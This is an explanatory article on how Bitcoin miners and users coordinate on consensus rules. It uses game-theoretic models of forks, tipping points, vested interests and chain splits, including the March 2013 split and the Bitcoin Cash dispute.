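# How miners coordinate on shared rules, and why partial adoption of a rule change can be unstable

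## What miners have to agree on

A proof-of-work cryptocurrency is a digital currency whose payment record, the blockchain, has no central keeper. Thousands of computers hold copies of it. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, was the first. Miners use computing power, or hash power, to add new payments to the record in batches called blocks, and they earn newly created coins for doing so. Those coins are worth something only if other people accept the blocks they came from. A miner considering different rules therefore has to guess which rules the other miners and the people who buy the coins will run.

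### How miners find blocks and earn coins

*Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, bases the currency on a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check. A miner gathers waiting transactions into a block and writes a short header containing a summary of those transactions, a reference to the previous block, and a filler value. The miner then runs the header through a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. If the number is below a set target, the miner has found a block. Otherwise, the miner changes the filler value and tries again.

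Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) ran a simplified version of the mining puzzle in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They hashed the word "blockchain" with a different number added each time until the output began with six zeros. That took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds on old hardware. A seventh zero makes the puzzle sixteen times harder on average, but their run needed 87 times as many guesses and lasted 78 minutes, which illustrates how much luck matters. Anyone can check either answer with a single hash. Mining works like a lottery because failed guesses bring a miner no closer to success. A miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of all hash power.

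Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same moment. Nodes, the computers that check blocks against the rules in the software their owners run, usually keep whichever block reached them first. The tie lasts until someone finds the next block, which extends only one of the two. Nodes on the losing side then switch to the branch with more accumulated work and discard the block they had, which is called a reorganisation. Nakamoto's paper refers to the longest chain, but Harding notes in *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* that since July 2010 the software has compared total work instead of length, because some blocks take more work than others.

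The most-work rule lets each node compare branches without trusting anyone. It also makes history hard to rewrite, because an attacker has to redo the work in every block after the altered one and still overtake everybody else. Under this rule, a miner earns nothing for a block on a branch that others have abandoned.

Nodes compare work only among valid branches. Harding stresses that hash power lets miners vote on the order of transactions, not on the rules. An attacker with more hash power than all other miners combined could reverse his own recent payment, but nodes would reject any block in which he created coins from nothing.

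The miner who finds a block collects the reward through the block's first transaction, called the coinbase transaction. The reward is a fixed subsidy of new coins plus the fees from the block's transactions. The subsidy began at 50 bitcoins and halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years. It is now 3.125 bitcoins, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), which put average fees in late November 2026 at only 0.0265 bitcoins a block. At that week's price of about $59,000 per bitcoin, a block earned its miner about $187,000, nearly all of it from the subsidy.

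The finder cannot spend this money for at least 100 blocks, about seventeen hours at the normal pace. The developer guide *Block Chain* explains that a reorganisation that discards the block also destroys its coinbase transaction, and without the wait the coins might already have passed to someone else. A miner who backs a branch therefore has to wait most of a day to sell the coins earned on it, while still paying for electricity.

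Bitcoin aims at one block every ten minutes. Every 2,016 blocks, nodes compare the time those blocks took with the two weeks they should have taken, and adjust the difficulty:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days ÷ days actually taken)

A single retarget can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter. Difficulty fell by 9.13% on 14 November 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). Thirteen days later it rose by 7.61%, which lowered the expected revenue of a miner with unchanged machines by 7.08%, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026).

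The retarget happens after a fixed number of blocks, however long they take. If half the hash power left just after an adjustment, blocks would come every twenty minutes and the next adjustment would take four weeks instead of two. This delay matters a great deal to a branch with few miners.

### Rules that bind and rules that don't

The 100-block wait before spending a mining reward is a consensus rule, which means a block must follow it to be valid. If a miner includes a transaction that spends a reward after only 60 blocks, every node that enforces the rule rejects the whole block, and the miner loses the reward for that block.

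A policy is weaker than a consensus rule. It governs what a miner puts into blocks or what a node passes on, but it isn't grounds for rejecting a block. Bitcoin Optech's *Waiting for confirmation*, a series on how nodes handle unconfirmed transactions, describes one such policy, a minimum fee. In 2023 a node running Bitcoin Core, the reference software, by default ignored any transaction that paid less than one satoshi (a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) per unit of size, but it still accepted blocks containing such transactions. Nodes can therefore agree on the chain even if their policies differ, but if their consensus rules differ they may not, and their owners can end up holding different currencies.

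How that happens depends on whether the change tightens or loosens the rules. Suppose a currency's blocks may hold at most 1 megabyte (MB), and some of its users lower the limit to 0.5 MB. This is a soft fork, a change that tightens the consensus rules. Every block that is valid under the new limit is also valid under the old one, so nodes that never updated still accept the smaller blocks. But if a miner on old software publishes a block of 0.8 MB, updated nodes reject it. If the updated miners have most of the hash power, their branch gathers more work, so the old nodes follow it too and the 0.8 MB block drops out of the record.

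Suppose they raise the limit to 2 MB. This is a hard fork, a rule change that allows blocks old nodes reject. When someone mines a 1.5 MB block, old nodes reject it and everything built on it, no matter how much work that branch contains. If some miners keep extending the old branch while the big-block branch stays ahead in work, the currency has a chain split, a lasting division into two branches that different nodes accept. Anyone who owned coins before the split owns them on both branches. Bitcoin split this way in 2017, when a dispute over the block size limit produced a second coin, Bitcoin Cash.

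A fork in this sense is a change of rules, which can split the currency but doesn't always. A hard fork to a 2 MB limit leaves a single chain if everybody adopts it, or if nobody keeps mining under the old limit. A soft fork to a 0.5 MB limit can also cause a split if the miners who enforce the new limit are in the minority.

*An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (Notland, Nowostawski and Li, 2023) classifies forks by how they change the set of valid blocks. A soft fork reduces the set, and a hard fork usually expands it. The paper also describes the bilateral fork, in which each side rejects the other's blocks. For example, raising the block size limit to 2 MB causes a bilateral fork if the new rules also require the first block after the changeover to be larger than 1 MB.

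### Who can do what

The same study covers 34 rule changes in Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash between 2009 and 2022. It compares developers to a legislature, miners to an executive, and node owners to a judiciary. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because dissenters can split off with their own copy of the ledger, and one company may belong to all three branches.

Miners choose which transactions to include in a block, which branch to extend, and whether to signal readiness for a rule change by setting a bit in the block. A mining chip can work on only one branch at a time. Miners cannot make a node accept a block that breaks the node's rules.

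Most miners don't decide for themselves what their blocks contain or signal. They join a mining pool, which combines the work of many miners and shares out the reward, giving each a steadier income. The pool's operator usually makes those decisions. Only a handful of pools assemble blocks, according to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, a paper on the risks of rule changes. Owners of mining machines can easily switch pools, but this is a check on the operator only if they monitor what the operator does.

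The owner of a node has the final say over which blocks that node accepts. But a node adds no blocks, and its refusal hurts a miner only if the node's owner would otherwise have bought or accepted the coins. Exchanges, custodians and payment companies have this leverage. An exchange whose nodes reject a branch cuts the branch's miners off from buyers. Exchanges also decide which branch trades under the old name and whether the other gets a market. The share of holdings and trade behind a branch is its economic weight, and very few people or companies may control it. For example, the prospectus of BlackRock's Bitcoin fund gives the fund's sponsor the right to choose which incompatible fork counts as bitcoin. Exchanges still need miners to keep a branch going.

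Developers write the software but cannot install it on other people's nodes. In a statement with 31 signatories, Bitcoin Core (2025) said that it avoids automatic updates, so the person running each node must decide whether to adopt a change. That same month, its developers removed the 83-byte default limit on one kind of embedded data, a policy change that The Block's *Bitcoin Core devs merge controversial OP_RETURN policy change into planned October release* (2025) described as controversial. The change could affect only nodes whose owners installed the new version, and owners have historically taken a median of about 40 weeks to upgrade. But the statement somewhat understates the developers' influence. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* credits them with something close to a veto, because it is so hard to get users to adopt rival software.

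Sources disagree about who has the most power over a rule change. Notland and colleagues conclude that miners have the power to make a change permanent, within limits set by users and the method of deployment. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* attributes the most power to exchanges and similar businesses once enough miners have signalled. The two views are closer than they seem, because a branch needs both miners to extend it and buyers for its coins.

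### A game with two stable outcomes

In game theory, a coordination game is one in which each player does best by matching the others. Suppose two miners, A and B, have equal hash power and each chooses between the 1 MB limit and the 2 MB limit, in the bilateral version where neither accepts the other's branch. Electricity costs each of them 1 a day. If both stay at 1 MB, each earns coins worth 3 a day. If both move to 2 MB, each earns coins worth 4, assuming buyers like the extra room. If they choose different limits, each mines a coin that nobody else accepts, sells nothing, and still pays for electricity. The table gives daily profit, A's first.

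| | B stays at 1 MB | B moves to 2 MB |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays at 1 MB** | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **A moves to 2 MB** | −1, −1 | 3, 3 |

The numbers are invented, and the penalty for splitting is deliberately harsh. Real branches can keep some of their users after a split. Yaga and colleagues note that when Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, hard forked in 2016, the old branch continued as Ethereum Classic.

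A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Both miners staying is one, since A's profit would drop from 2 to −1 if A moved while B stayed. Both moving is another. Yiu (2021), in *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development*, reports a similar result from earlier studies of hard forks, in which everyone staying or everyone upgrading can be an equilibrium, depending on who the users are and what they stand to gain. Both equilibria can exist even if the miners prefer different limits. For example, if A's profit were 3 under the old limit and 2 under the new, with B's profits unchanged, each miner would still do worse by splitting from the other than by accepting the limit it likes less.

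A convention is an equilibrium that people keep to because they expect everyone else to, even though another equilibrium would also have been stable. Driving on the left is the usual example. A block size limit is partly a convention. Unlike the choice of which side to drive on, it has technical consequences, but a miner's most immediate reason to observe it is that other miners do.

Network effects and strategic complements explain why the pull is so strong. Something has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a coin does when more shops and exchanges accept it. Strategic complements are choices that become more attractive to each player as more players make them. Moving is such a choice in the table, where A loses 3 by moving if B stays but gains 4 by moving if B moves too.

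Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will move. A's expected payoff from moving is then 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, and its expected payoff from staying is 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 3/7, about 43%. A does better to move above this tipping point and to stay below it. With many miners, the share of hash power that has already moved has much the same effect as *p*.

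The tipping point also explains why an equilibrium may not be stable. If each miner moves with a probability of exactly 3/7, neither gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If A comes to think B has a 45% chance of moving, A does better by moving for certain, and then B does better by moving too. In a stable equilibrium, small deviations die out, as they do when both miners use the same limit. If both are at 1 MB and B tries the larger limit for a day, B loses money and goes back.

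A stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. Two miners at 1 MB earn 2 each and could earn 3 each at 2 MB, but only if both switch, so a miner who doubts the other has good reason to stay at 1 MB. The higher profit also doesn't show that 2 MB is better for everyone, because the table includes only miners. Larger blocks take more storage and bandwidth to check, and the people who run nodes have to supply both without receiving any of the reward.

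## Why all or nothing is stable: the miners' adoption game

When two miners split, each is left with a coin that nobody else accepts. With more miners, both branches can keep enough support for their coins to have some value, so a split may last. Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2019) worked out when this can happen in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem*. A shorter paper by the same four economists, *Blockchains, coordination and forks*, applies their theory to a hard fork with six miners, using numbers small enough to check by hand.

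### Six miners and two branches

The six miners extend a single chain up to a certain block. After that, each can work under the old rules or the new ones, and neither side accepts the other's blocks. A miner can change branches whenever someone finds a block. It keeps the coins it earns until some random moment, when it leaves the game and sells them all to a replacement. What a block reward fetches then depends on how many miners are working on its branch. Biais and colleagues write G(K) for the value of a reward when K miners are on the branch, and assume these values:

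| Miners on the branch (K) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of a block reward, G(K)** | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

A coin with one miner is worthless because agreement takes at least two miners. G never falls as K rises, so the miners' choices are strategic complements.

A miner may also have private reasons to like or dislike the new rules. The model accounts for these by multiplying the reward for a new-rule block by 1 + *b*, where *b* can differ from miner to miner. A new-rule block is worth 1.5 times as much to a miner if *b* is 0.5, and half as much if *b* is −0.5. The lowest values of *b* are just above −1, so a new-rule block is always worth something if enough others adopt.

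Private benefits can be commercial. The chip maker Bitmain owned a patented mining shortcut that it could use more freely on Bitcoin Cash than on Bitcoin. Bitcoin Gold, another 2017 offshoot, shut out specialised mining chips, which helped people who mined with ordinary graphics cards. Its developers also mined 100,000 coins for themselves before opening the chain to the public. A miner's *b* can also reflect a belief about what the rules should be.

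### Why everyone or no one

If nobody has adopted the new rules, a miner who tries them alone earns (1 + *b*) × G(1), which is zero however large *b* is, instead of the 1 it would earn on the old branch. If everybody has adopted them, a miner who stays earns 1 + *b*, and one who goes back to the old rules alone earns zero. Universal refusal and universal adoption are therefore both equilibria, whatever the miners' private benefits.

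Miners can get stuck with rules that all of them dislike. If *b* is −0.5 for all six miners and all have adopted the change, each earns 0.5 a block instead of the 1 it could have earned under the old rules. But the first to switch back would earn nothing. Conversely, a popular change can fail. Biais and colleagues give the example of SegWit2x, a plan for larger blocks that never caught on in 2017 even though many pool operators had predicted its success.

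This result depends on private benefits being a multiple of the coin's value. If a sponsor paid miners more dollars for each new-rule block than an ordinary block was worth, a miner would adopt even if nobody else did, so universal refusal would no longer be an equilibrium.

The result also applies only to miners who move alone. Two miners who left the old chain together would each earn (1 + *b*)/4, which is more than 1 if *b* exceeds 3. Three would gain by leaving together if *b* exceeds 1, four if it exceeds 1/3, and five if it exceeds 0. Mining pools make such joint moves much easier. In May 2018, ten pools had about 86% of Bitcoin's hash power, according to Biais and colleagues, so a few operators could move most of the network.

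### When a split can last

Suppose miners 1 and 2 adopt the new rules and the other four refuse. A new-rule block is worth (1 + *b*)/4 to an adopter. If the adopter instead spends its time on an old-rule block, that block will be worth 3/4. Adopting is at least as good if

(1 + *b*)/4 ≥ 3/4, or *b* ≥ 2.

The other four face the same comparison, so each has no reason to adopt if its own *b* is at most 2. The split can last only if the two adopters each value a new-rule block at three or more times its market price and none of the other four values it at more than three times that price.

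More generally, suppose *K* of *M* miners are in the majority and have no private reason to prefer either side. The minority then needs a private benefit of at least G(*K*)/G(*M* − *K*) − 1. With four miners against two, the minimum is 3 − 1 = 2. The minority can also be the side that keeps the old rules, which is how Biais and colleagues explain the miners who rejected Ethereum's 2016 hard fork for ideological reasons.

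The comparison above is for a miner who switches for one block and then returns. A miner who leaves for good changes the number of miners on both branches. If an adopter moved permanently to the old branch, that branch would have five miners and its blocks would be worth 1, so the adopter would stay only if *b* were at least 3. If one of the other four moved permanently to the new branch, that branch would have three miners, and the miner would gain from moving if *b* were above 1/2.

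Permanent moves don't upset the equilibrium in the formal proof because all the miners would restart both branches from the point of the split once a deserter had earned enough coins on its new branch to want to stay there. This would wipe out the deserter's earnings, but also everyone else's. Real miners would be reluctant to do this, so a split in which the adopters' *b* is only a little over 2 is probably more fragile than the theorem implies.

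### How unsold coins entrench a split

A split can outlast the private benefits that started it. Patented equipment becomes obsolete, and a miner's enthusiasm can fade. But by then the miner may own many coins from its branch, and leaving would make them less valuable. Biais and colleagues call these holdings vested interests.

Take one of the two miners on the new branch, and suppose it has found *N* blocks there since the split. If it has to sell while both miners are still at work, its coins are worth *N*(1 + *b*)/4. If it has to sell just after moving to the old branch, only one miner is left on the new one and the coins are worth nothing. On the other hand, each block it finds on the new branch earns it less than an old-rule block would if *b* has fallen below 2. Let *T* be the number of blocks the miner expects to find before it sells. The condition in the paper's proof then simplifies,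 for this case, to

*N*(1 + *b*) ≥ *T*(2 − *b*).

Suppose *T* is 10 and the private benefit *b* has fallen to 0. The miner stays if it already has at least 20 blocks on the new branch. If *b* has only fallen to 1, five blocks are enough. As time passes, *N* grows for miners on both branches, so they all have more to lose by leaving.

Vested interests can, in theory, sustain a split even among miners who agree on the rules. Suppose five equally powerful miners each expect to find ten blocks before selling, and all of them expect a majority to abandon the most recent blocks and build a new branch from an earlier point. With the values of G that Biais and colleagues use for this example, a lasting split is possible if two miners found more than five of the abandoned blocks each and the other three found fewer than ten each. The two stay on the original branch to protect what they earned there.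 However, the lasting splits that the paper describes all began with disputes over rules.

The argument works only for miners who are large enough to affect the coin's price and who keep their coins. A pool that has 10% of a branch's hash power and sells its rewards as soon as the 100-block wait ends has about ten blocks' worth of locked rewards at any time. This gives the pool some reason to support its branch, but much less reason than a miner has who has saved every reward since the split.

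### Who gains from a split

Suppose *b* is 2.5 for two of the six miners and 0.5 for the other four. All of them like the new rules, but two like them much more. The table shows what a block is worth to the miner who finds it.

| Outcome | Each of the two keenest miners | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody adopts** | 1 | 1 |
| **Only the keenest two adopt** | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| **Everybody adopts** | 3.5 | 1.5 |

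The split is an equilibrium even though it is the worst outcome for all six. Biais and colleagues point out that whenever all the miners favour the change, each would do better under universal adoption than in the split.

It is less clear whether a split is better than universal refusal. The two adopters prefer the split if their *b* exceeds 3, and the four refusers always lose from it. The value of a block, summed over all six miners, is higher in the split only if the adopters' *b* exceeds 5. These calculations leave out users, who may value the choice between two coins or may find that fewer people accept the one they hold.

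### Where the tipping point lies

The same values of G show how many miners must adopt the rule before the others want to join. The next table gives the *b* at which blocks on the new and old branches are worth the same.

| Miners who have adopted | Old-rule block | New-rule block, before private benefit | Break-even *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | None is high enough |
| **2** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
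| **3** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **4** | 1/4 | 3/4 | −2/3 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | Any *b* is high enough |

Suppose *b* is 0.25 for all six miners. With two adopters, a new-rule block is worth about 0.31 and an old-rule block 0.75, so the adopters want to return to the old rule. With three, a new-rule block is worth 0.625 and an old-rule block 0.5, so the refusers want to join. The tipping point is between two and three adopters. If *b* were −0.5, the tipping point would be between three and four.

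A more attractive change needs fewer early adopters, but always more than one. At a *b* of 2.5 the tipping point is between one and two, and raising *b* further never brings it below one.

If all six miners have the same *b*, partial adoption is stable only at the exact break-even values in the table, at least before vested interests build up. At a *b* of exactly 0, for example, with three miners on each side, all would be indifferent, but if one moved, the rest of its old branch would want to follow. A more durable split needs miners who differ in how much they want the change.

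### Which equilibrium miners choose

The two propositions show that full adoption and no adoption are both equilibria, but they don't show which one miners will reach. Miners may fail to reach the more profitable one if they doubt that others will choose it.

Risk dominance is one way to take this into account. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. In the earlier game between A and B, moving to 2 MB blocks was better whenever the other miner's chance of moving exceeded 3/7. Since 3/7 is less than 1/2, moving is risk-dominant, and both miners also earn more if they both move. Suppose instead that a miner who moves alone loses an extra 2 a day, making its profit −3 instead of −1. The tipping point rises to 5/9, and staying at 1 MB becomes risk-dominant, even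 though both miners would still earn more if they both moved.

A similar test works for six miners. Suppose a miner has no idea how many of the other five will adopt, and gives each number from zero to five the same probability, 1/6. If it adopts, the new branch will have between one and six miners, each number equally likely. Its expected reward per block is

(1 + *b*) × (0 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 3/4 + 1 + 1)/6 = (1 + *b*) × 7/12.

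If the miner refuses, the old branch will also have between one and six miners with equal probability, so the miner's expected reward is 7/12. The miner therefore adopts if *b* exceeds 0. The particular values of G don't matter, as long as the two branches have the same value when they have the same number of miners. If the market valued the new coin 20% lower because the old branch kept the familiar name, *b* would have to exceed 0.25.

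Switching costs raise the bar too. Let *s* be the cost of new software, testing and lost mining time, spread over the blocks the miner expects to find and measured as a fraction of a full reward. The miner now adopts if (1 + *b*) × 7/12 − *s* exceeds 7/12, or

*b* > 12*s*/7.

If the cost is 7% of a full reward per block, *b* must exceed 12%. Miners this unsure of one another would refuse a change worth 10% to each, even though all six would gain by adopting it together.

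The assumption that every number of other adopters is equally likely follows from a small change to the game. In a global game, which the economists Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, players have slightly different information about the payoffs. Suppose each miner makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of a common *b*, and adopts if the estimate is above some cutoff. A miner whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff is equally likely to have the highest estimate of the six, the lowest, or any rank in between. So the number of others above the cutoff is equally likely to be anything from zero to five. This remains true even if the errors are tiny, so a miner can know *b* almost exactly and still not know how many others will adopt.

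In many global games this uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium. The argument starts with players whose estimates are so extreme that they would adopt, or refuse, whatever the others did. A player with a slightly less extreme estimate knows that some of the others may be such players, and this settles its own choice too. Repeating this step from both extremes leads to the cutoff.

In the six-miner game, a lone adopter earns nothing at any *b*, so no value of *b* makes adopting the best choice regardless of what the others do. Universal refusal can therefore persist even when miners have different information. The rule that miners adopt when *b* exceeds 0 would be a firm prediction only if there were at least a small chance that miners would adopt whatever the others did, for example because a sponsor paid cash for new-rule blocks, and some chance that they would refuse regardless. Otherwise,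 the rule identifies the safer choice for an uncertain miner, but the miners may still settle on the other one.

### What it costs to get enough people to take part

In *Tokenomics and blockchain fragmentation*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Shin (2026) uses a global game to study how much a blockchain must pay its validators. These are the people who maintain the chain, and on a proof-of-work chain they are the miners. Each validator can contribute at a cost *c* or opt out and receive nothing. Contributors earn a reward *ρ* if at least a share *κ̂* of all validators contribute. Otherwise they lose what they spent. Costs differ slightly between validators.

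A validator at the cutoff again considers every level of participation equally likely, so it puts the chance of success at 1 − *κ̂*. It breaks even when *c* = *ρ*(1 − *κ̂*). The lowest reward that keeps the system going is therefore

*ρ* = *c*/(1 − *κ̂*).

Each validator must receive three times its cost, *c*, if two thirds of validators have to take part, and ten times its cost if 90% do. If all of them have to, no finite reward is enough. Better technology can reduce *c*, but validators must still be paid extra for the risk that others won't take part.

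Users ultimately pay these rewards through fees. Shin concludes that a blockchain with a high threshold has to limit its capacity so that users bid up the price of space. Users who can't afford that price go to blockchains that require less agreement and are less secure. He sees this in the split of activity among Ethereum, Solana and Tron, each collecting fees at an annual rate of about $500 million to $600 million by late 2025. The split fits the theory, but the paper doesn't measure *κ̂* for any of the three, and users may also choose a blockchain for its speed or applications.

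The model needs some adjustment before it can explain rule changes. A validator who opts out in the model earns nothing, whereas a miner who refuses a new rule can keep earning on the old branch. Bitcoin also has no fixed share of miners who must approve each block. Shin describes the equilibrium as unique, but he assumes that every validator's cost is positive, so nobody wants to contribute alone and universal opting out is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium is unique only if there is some chance that some validators would contribute regardless of what others do. The formula is still a useful warning about changes that need nearly everybody to join, because the compensation for uncertainty rises very steeply as the required share approaches 100%.

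### How one pool ended the split of March 2013

Bitcoin miners had to choose an equilibrium quickly on 11 March 2013. Some had installed version 0.8 of the software, and one of their blocks was invalid under version 0.7. The chain split, although nobody had intended a hard fork. Most of the hash power was on the 0.8 branch.

Biais and colleagues reproduce part of the online discussion that followed. The developer Gavin Andresen initially favoured the 0.8 branch, on the principle that "majority hashpower wins". Another developer, Luke Dashjr, objected that this would amount to a hard fork. The operator of BTC Guild, one of the largest pools, said it could restore the 0.7 majority by itself and asked for confirmation that it should. It then went back to 0.7, and the other miners followed. The split took about eight hours to resolve. Miners lost the rewards from more than 24 blocks on the 0.8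 branch, including some of BTC Guild's own.

In terms of the six-miner game, BTC Guild alone was large enough to carry the network past the tipping point. To switch, it gave up a vested interest in the 0.8 branch that was only a few hours old. This may have been a sacrifice for the common good, but Narayanan, a computer scientist who wrote about the episode, noted that it could also have been profitable. If BTC Guild expected the 0.7 branch to win anyway, every further block it mined on the 0.8 branch was wasted effort.

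Talking seems to have helped in 2013 because everybody wanted a single chain and only had to agree on which one. Biais and colleagues say communication was ineffective during the Ethereum dispute of 2016 and the SegWit2x dispute of 2017. Participants in those disputes also disagreed about which rules they wanted, and discussion could reveal that disagreement without settling it.

### Whether a vote can prevent a bad split

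A formal vote might give everybody the same expectation about which rules will prevail. In her 2019 talk *Blockchain upgrades as a coordination game*, Hurder presented research with Barrera on whether such a vote would prevent harmful splits. The players in their model are users of a blockchain who care about both its rules and how many others use it. Some prefer the existing rules and others prefer a proposed change. They vote, see the result, and then decide whether to stay together.

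Some splits in this model collapse because the smaller group would rather rejoin the larger one. Others last and are worthwhile, since reuniting would make one of the groups worse off. In a range between these, which Hurder calls the Brexit section, a split lasts even though everybody would prefer to reunite. The six miners with private benefits of 2.5 and 0.5 are in much the same position, because each would gain from a joint move that none can make alone.

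Barrera and Hurder compared majority rule with quadratic voting, in which people can cast extra votes on an issue at a rising price. Quadratic voting lets a minority with strong feelings defeat a majority with weak ones. When a rule change is very small, the voting system affects which rules win, but nobody cares enough to leave. When it is very large, people split under either system, and it is better that they do. For changes in between, both systems lead to splits that people regret, though not for the same proposals. Switching from one system to the other would prevent some of these splits and cause others.

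A vote has limited power here because the losers can leave. Arruñada and Garicano (2018) argue in *Blockchain* that the freedom to split protects members from exploitation by whoever controls the platform, but also makes it harder for everybody to adapt together. According to Hurder, the difficulty in leaving a blockchain is finding enough others to come along, whereas political secession is expensive.

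### How realistic the assumptions are

The biggest simplification in the six-miner game is that it weights all miners equally, so a pool with 30% of the hash power has the same effect on G as one with 3%. In practice, a large pool can move a network past its tipping point, as BTC Guild did. A small miner can hardly affect a coin's value, so it has little reason to stay on a branch just to protect its savings. *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019) supports this with a different model, in which miners choose between two coins. If all the uncommitted miners are small, only the miners who were committed to the weaker coin from the start remain loyal to it in equilibrium.

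Miners in the game also have no outside market for their coins, so they hold everything until they leave. This makes vested interests look stronger than they would be for a pool that regularly sells coins to pay its electricity bill. A miner with access to an exchange can mine whichever coin currently pays more and trade it for the one it prefers to own, so its views about the rules need not determine which coin it mines.

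*Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) notes that the model by Biais and colleagues also leaves out the strategy of withholding blocks. A real miner can keep a new block secret and publish it when doing so will waste the most work by other miners.

The main model also keeps difficulty fixed, which is reasonable only until the next retarget. After that, blocks are easier to mine on a branch with fewer miners. Biais and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a "crowding out" effect, which draws miners towards the smaller branch and counteracts the incentive to join the larger one. They do not solve for the resulting equilibrium.

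Ethereum Classic shows how much this matters. In May 2018 its coin was worth about 3% as much as Ethereum's. If blocks on the two branches had been equally hard to find, a miner would have needed a *b* of about 32 to prefer Ethereum Classic. But Ethereum Classic had about 3.5% as much hash power, which made its blocks roughly 29 times easier to find. If both branches paid the same number of coins per block at the same pace, a machine on Ethereum Classic earned about 86% of what it would have earned on Ethereum, so a *b* of 0.17 was enough to make up the difference.

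It is also doubtful that the number of miners gives a coin its value. Biais and colleagues support this assumption by citing the 2013 split, when bitcoin's price fell from about $48 to $36 in two hours once people realised what had happened. The fall suggests that a split can hurt a currency, but buyers may have been reacting to doubt about which payments would survive, regardless of how many miners were on each branch. *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* (2026) gives more weight to exchanges and similar businesses. If they settle on a branch first, its price rises and miners have a reason to follow. The miners' choices are then still linked, but the tipping point depends on how many buyers each branch is expected to keep.

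## When users disagree: how large a minority can sustain its own branch

The number of buyers a branch keeps depends on how strongly people feel about its rules and how much they mind having fewer people to trade with. Lee, Moroz and Parkes (2020), in *The Political Economy of Blockchain Governance*, adapted a model of elections to study how users choose between branches. Each user in the model transacts on a single branch and most closely resembles a coin owner who runs a node. The model has no miners, so it shows which branches users would support if somebody kept adding blocks to both.

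### How a user chooses a branch

Lee and colleagues place all possible rules on a line, much as political scientists place parties from left to right. If the dispute is about block size, a point further right could stand for a larger limit. The existing rule is at 0 and the proposed one at *p*. Each user has an ideal rule, *t*. A user who joins a branch with rule *p* and a share *q* of all users gets a utility of

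−(*p* − *t*)² + αG(*q*).

The first term is a user's loss from living with a rule other than their ideal, and it rises with the square of the distance between the two. The second is the benefit of sharing a branch with other users. G(*q*) rises from 0 on an empty branch to 1 on a branch with everybody, and α measures how much users care about this benefit. In the miners' game, a coin with one miner was worthless however much that miner liked the rules. Here the two terms add instead of multiplying, so a user who prefers a branch's rule strongly enough would join it even if it were nearly empty.

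Staying on the old branch gives the same user −*t*² + αG(1 − *q*). For a proposal to the right of 0, comparing the two shows that the user adopts if

*t* ≥ *p*/2 − α[G(*q*) − G(1 − *q*)]/(2*p*).

A user whose ideal equals the right-hand side is indifferent between the two branches. Without network effects, that user would be halfway between the two rules. If users expect the new branch to be smaller, the indifferent user is further to the right, because only people who prefer the new rule more strongly will accept a branch with fewer users.

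A calculation on this utility function shows how much support different proposals would win. Suppose ideals range evenly from −1 to 1, G(*q*) = *q*, and α = 0.2. If the indifferent user is at *t*, everyone to the right adopts, so *q* = (1 − *t*)/2 and 2*q* − 1 = −*t*. Putting this into the condition gives *t* = *p*/2 + α*t*/(2*p*), and therefore

*t* = *p*²/(2*p* − α).

| Proposed rule, *p* | Indifferent user's ideal | Support |
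|---|---|---|
| **0.11** | 0.61 | 20% |
| **0.2** | 0.20 | 40% |
| **0.5** | 0.31 | 34% |
| **1** | 0.56 | 22% |

### Why a bold proposal can beat a timid one

The proposal at 0.11 changes so little that hardly anyone would leave the other users for it. Even a user whose ideal is 1 would gain only 0.21 from the better rule and lose 0.2 by moving to an empty branch. With a proposal at 0.2, the same user gains 0.36 from the rule, and people with milder views also gain enough to move. Above 0.2, the proposal starts to lose more moderates than it gains.

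In this example, support peaks when *p* equals α, at a share of (1 − α)/2. If users cared more about sharing a branch with others, the most popular proposal would be a bigger change, but fewer users would support it. With α at 0.5, for example, the most popular proposal would be at *p* = 0.5 and have 25% support.

Standard models of elections predict that moderate changes win more votes than extreme ones, but Bitcoin Cash, with its 8 MB blocks, survived in 2017 after attempts at 2, 4 and 7 MB had failed. Lee and colleagues suggest that network effects explain this, though other explanations also fit. For instance, Arruñada and Garicano describe the people who launched Bitcoin Cash as a small and well-coordinated coalition, which could have helped a more modest proposal too.

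Lee and colleagues restrict their general results to proposals at least √α away from the existing rule, or about 0.45 here. Beyond that distance, a bolder proposal never wins more support, because the policy term in the formula, *p*/2, grows at least as fast as the network term shrinks. A bolder proposal can therefore win more support only among the smaller proposals that their general results leave out. The calculation above still holds for those proposals, since the proof that there is a single equilibrium requires only *p* > α/2 in this example.

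### When partial adoption corrects itself

The same condition determines whether a split among users is stable. If everybody expects 50% of users to adopt the proposal at 0.2, only 45% will want to. If users then revise their expectations to 45%, support falls to 42.5%, and it keeps falling by smaller steps until it reaches 40%. If they had started by expecting 30%, support would have risen towards 40%.

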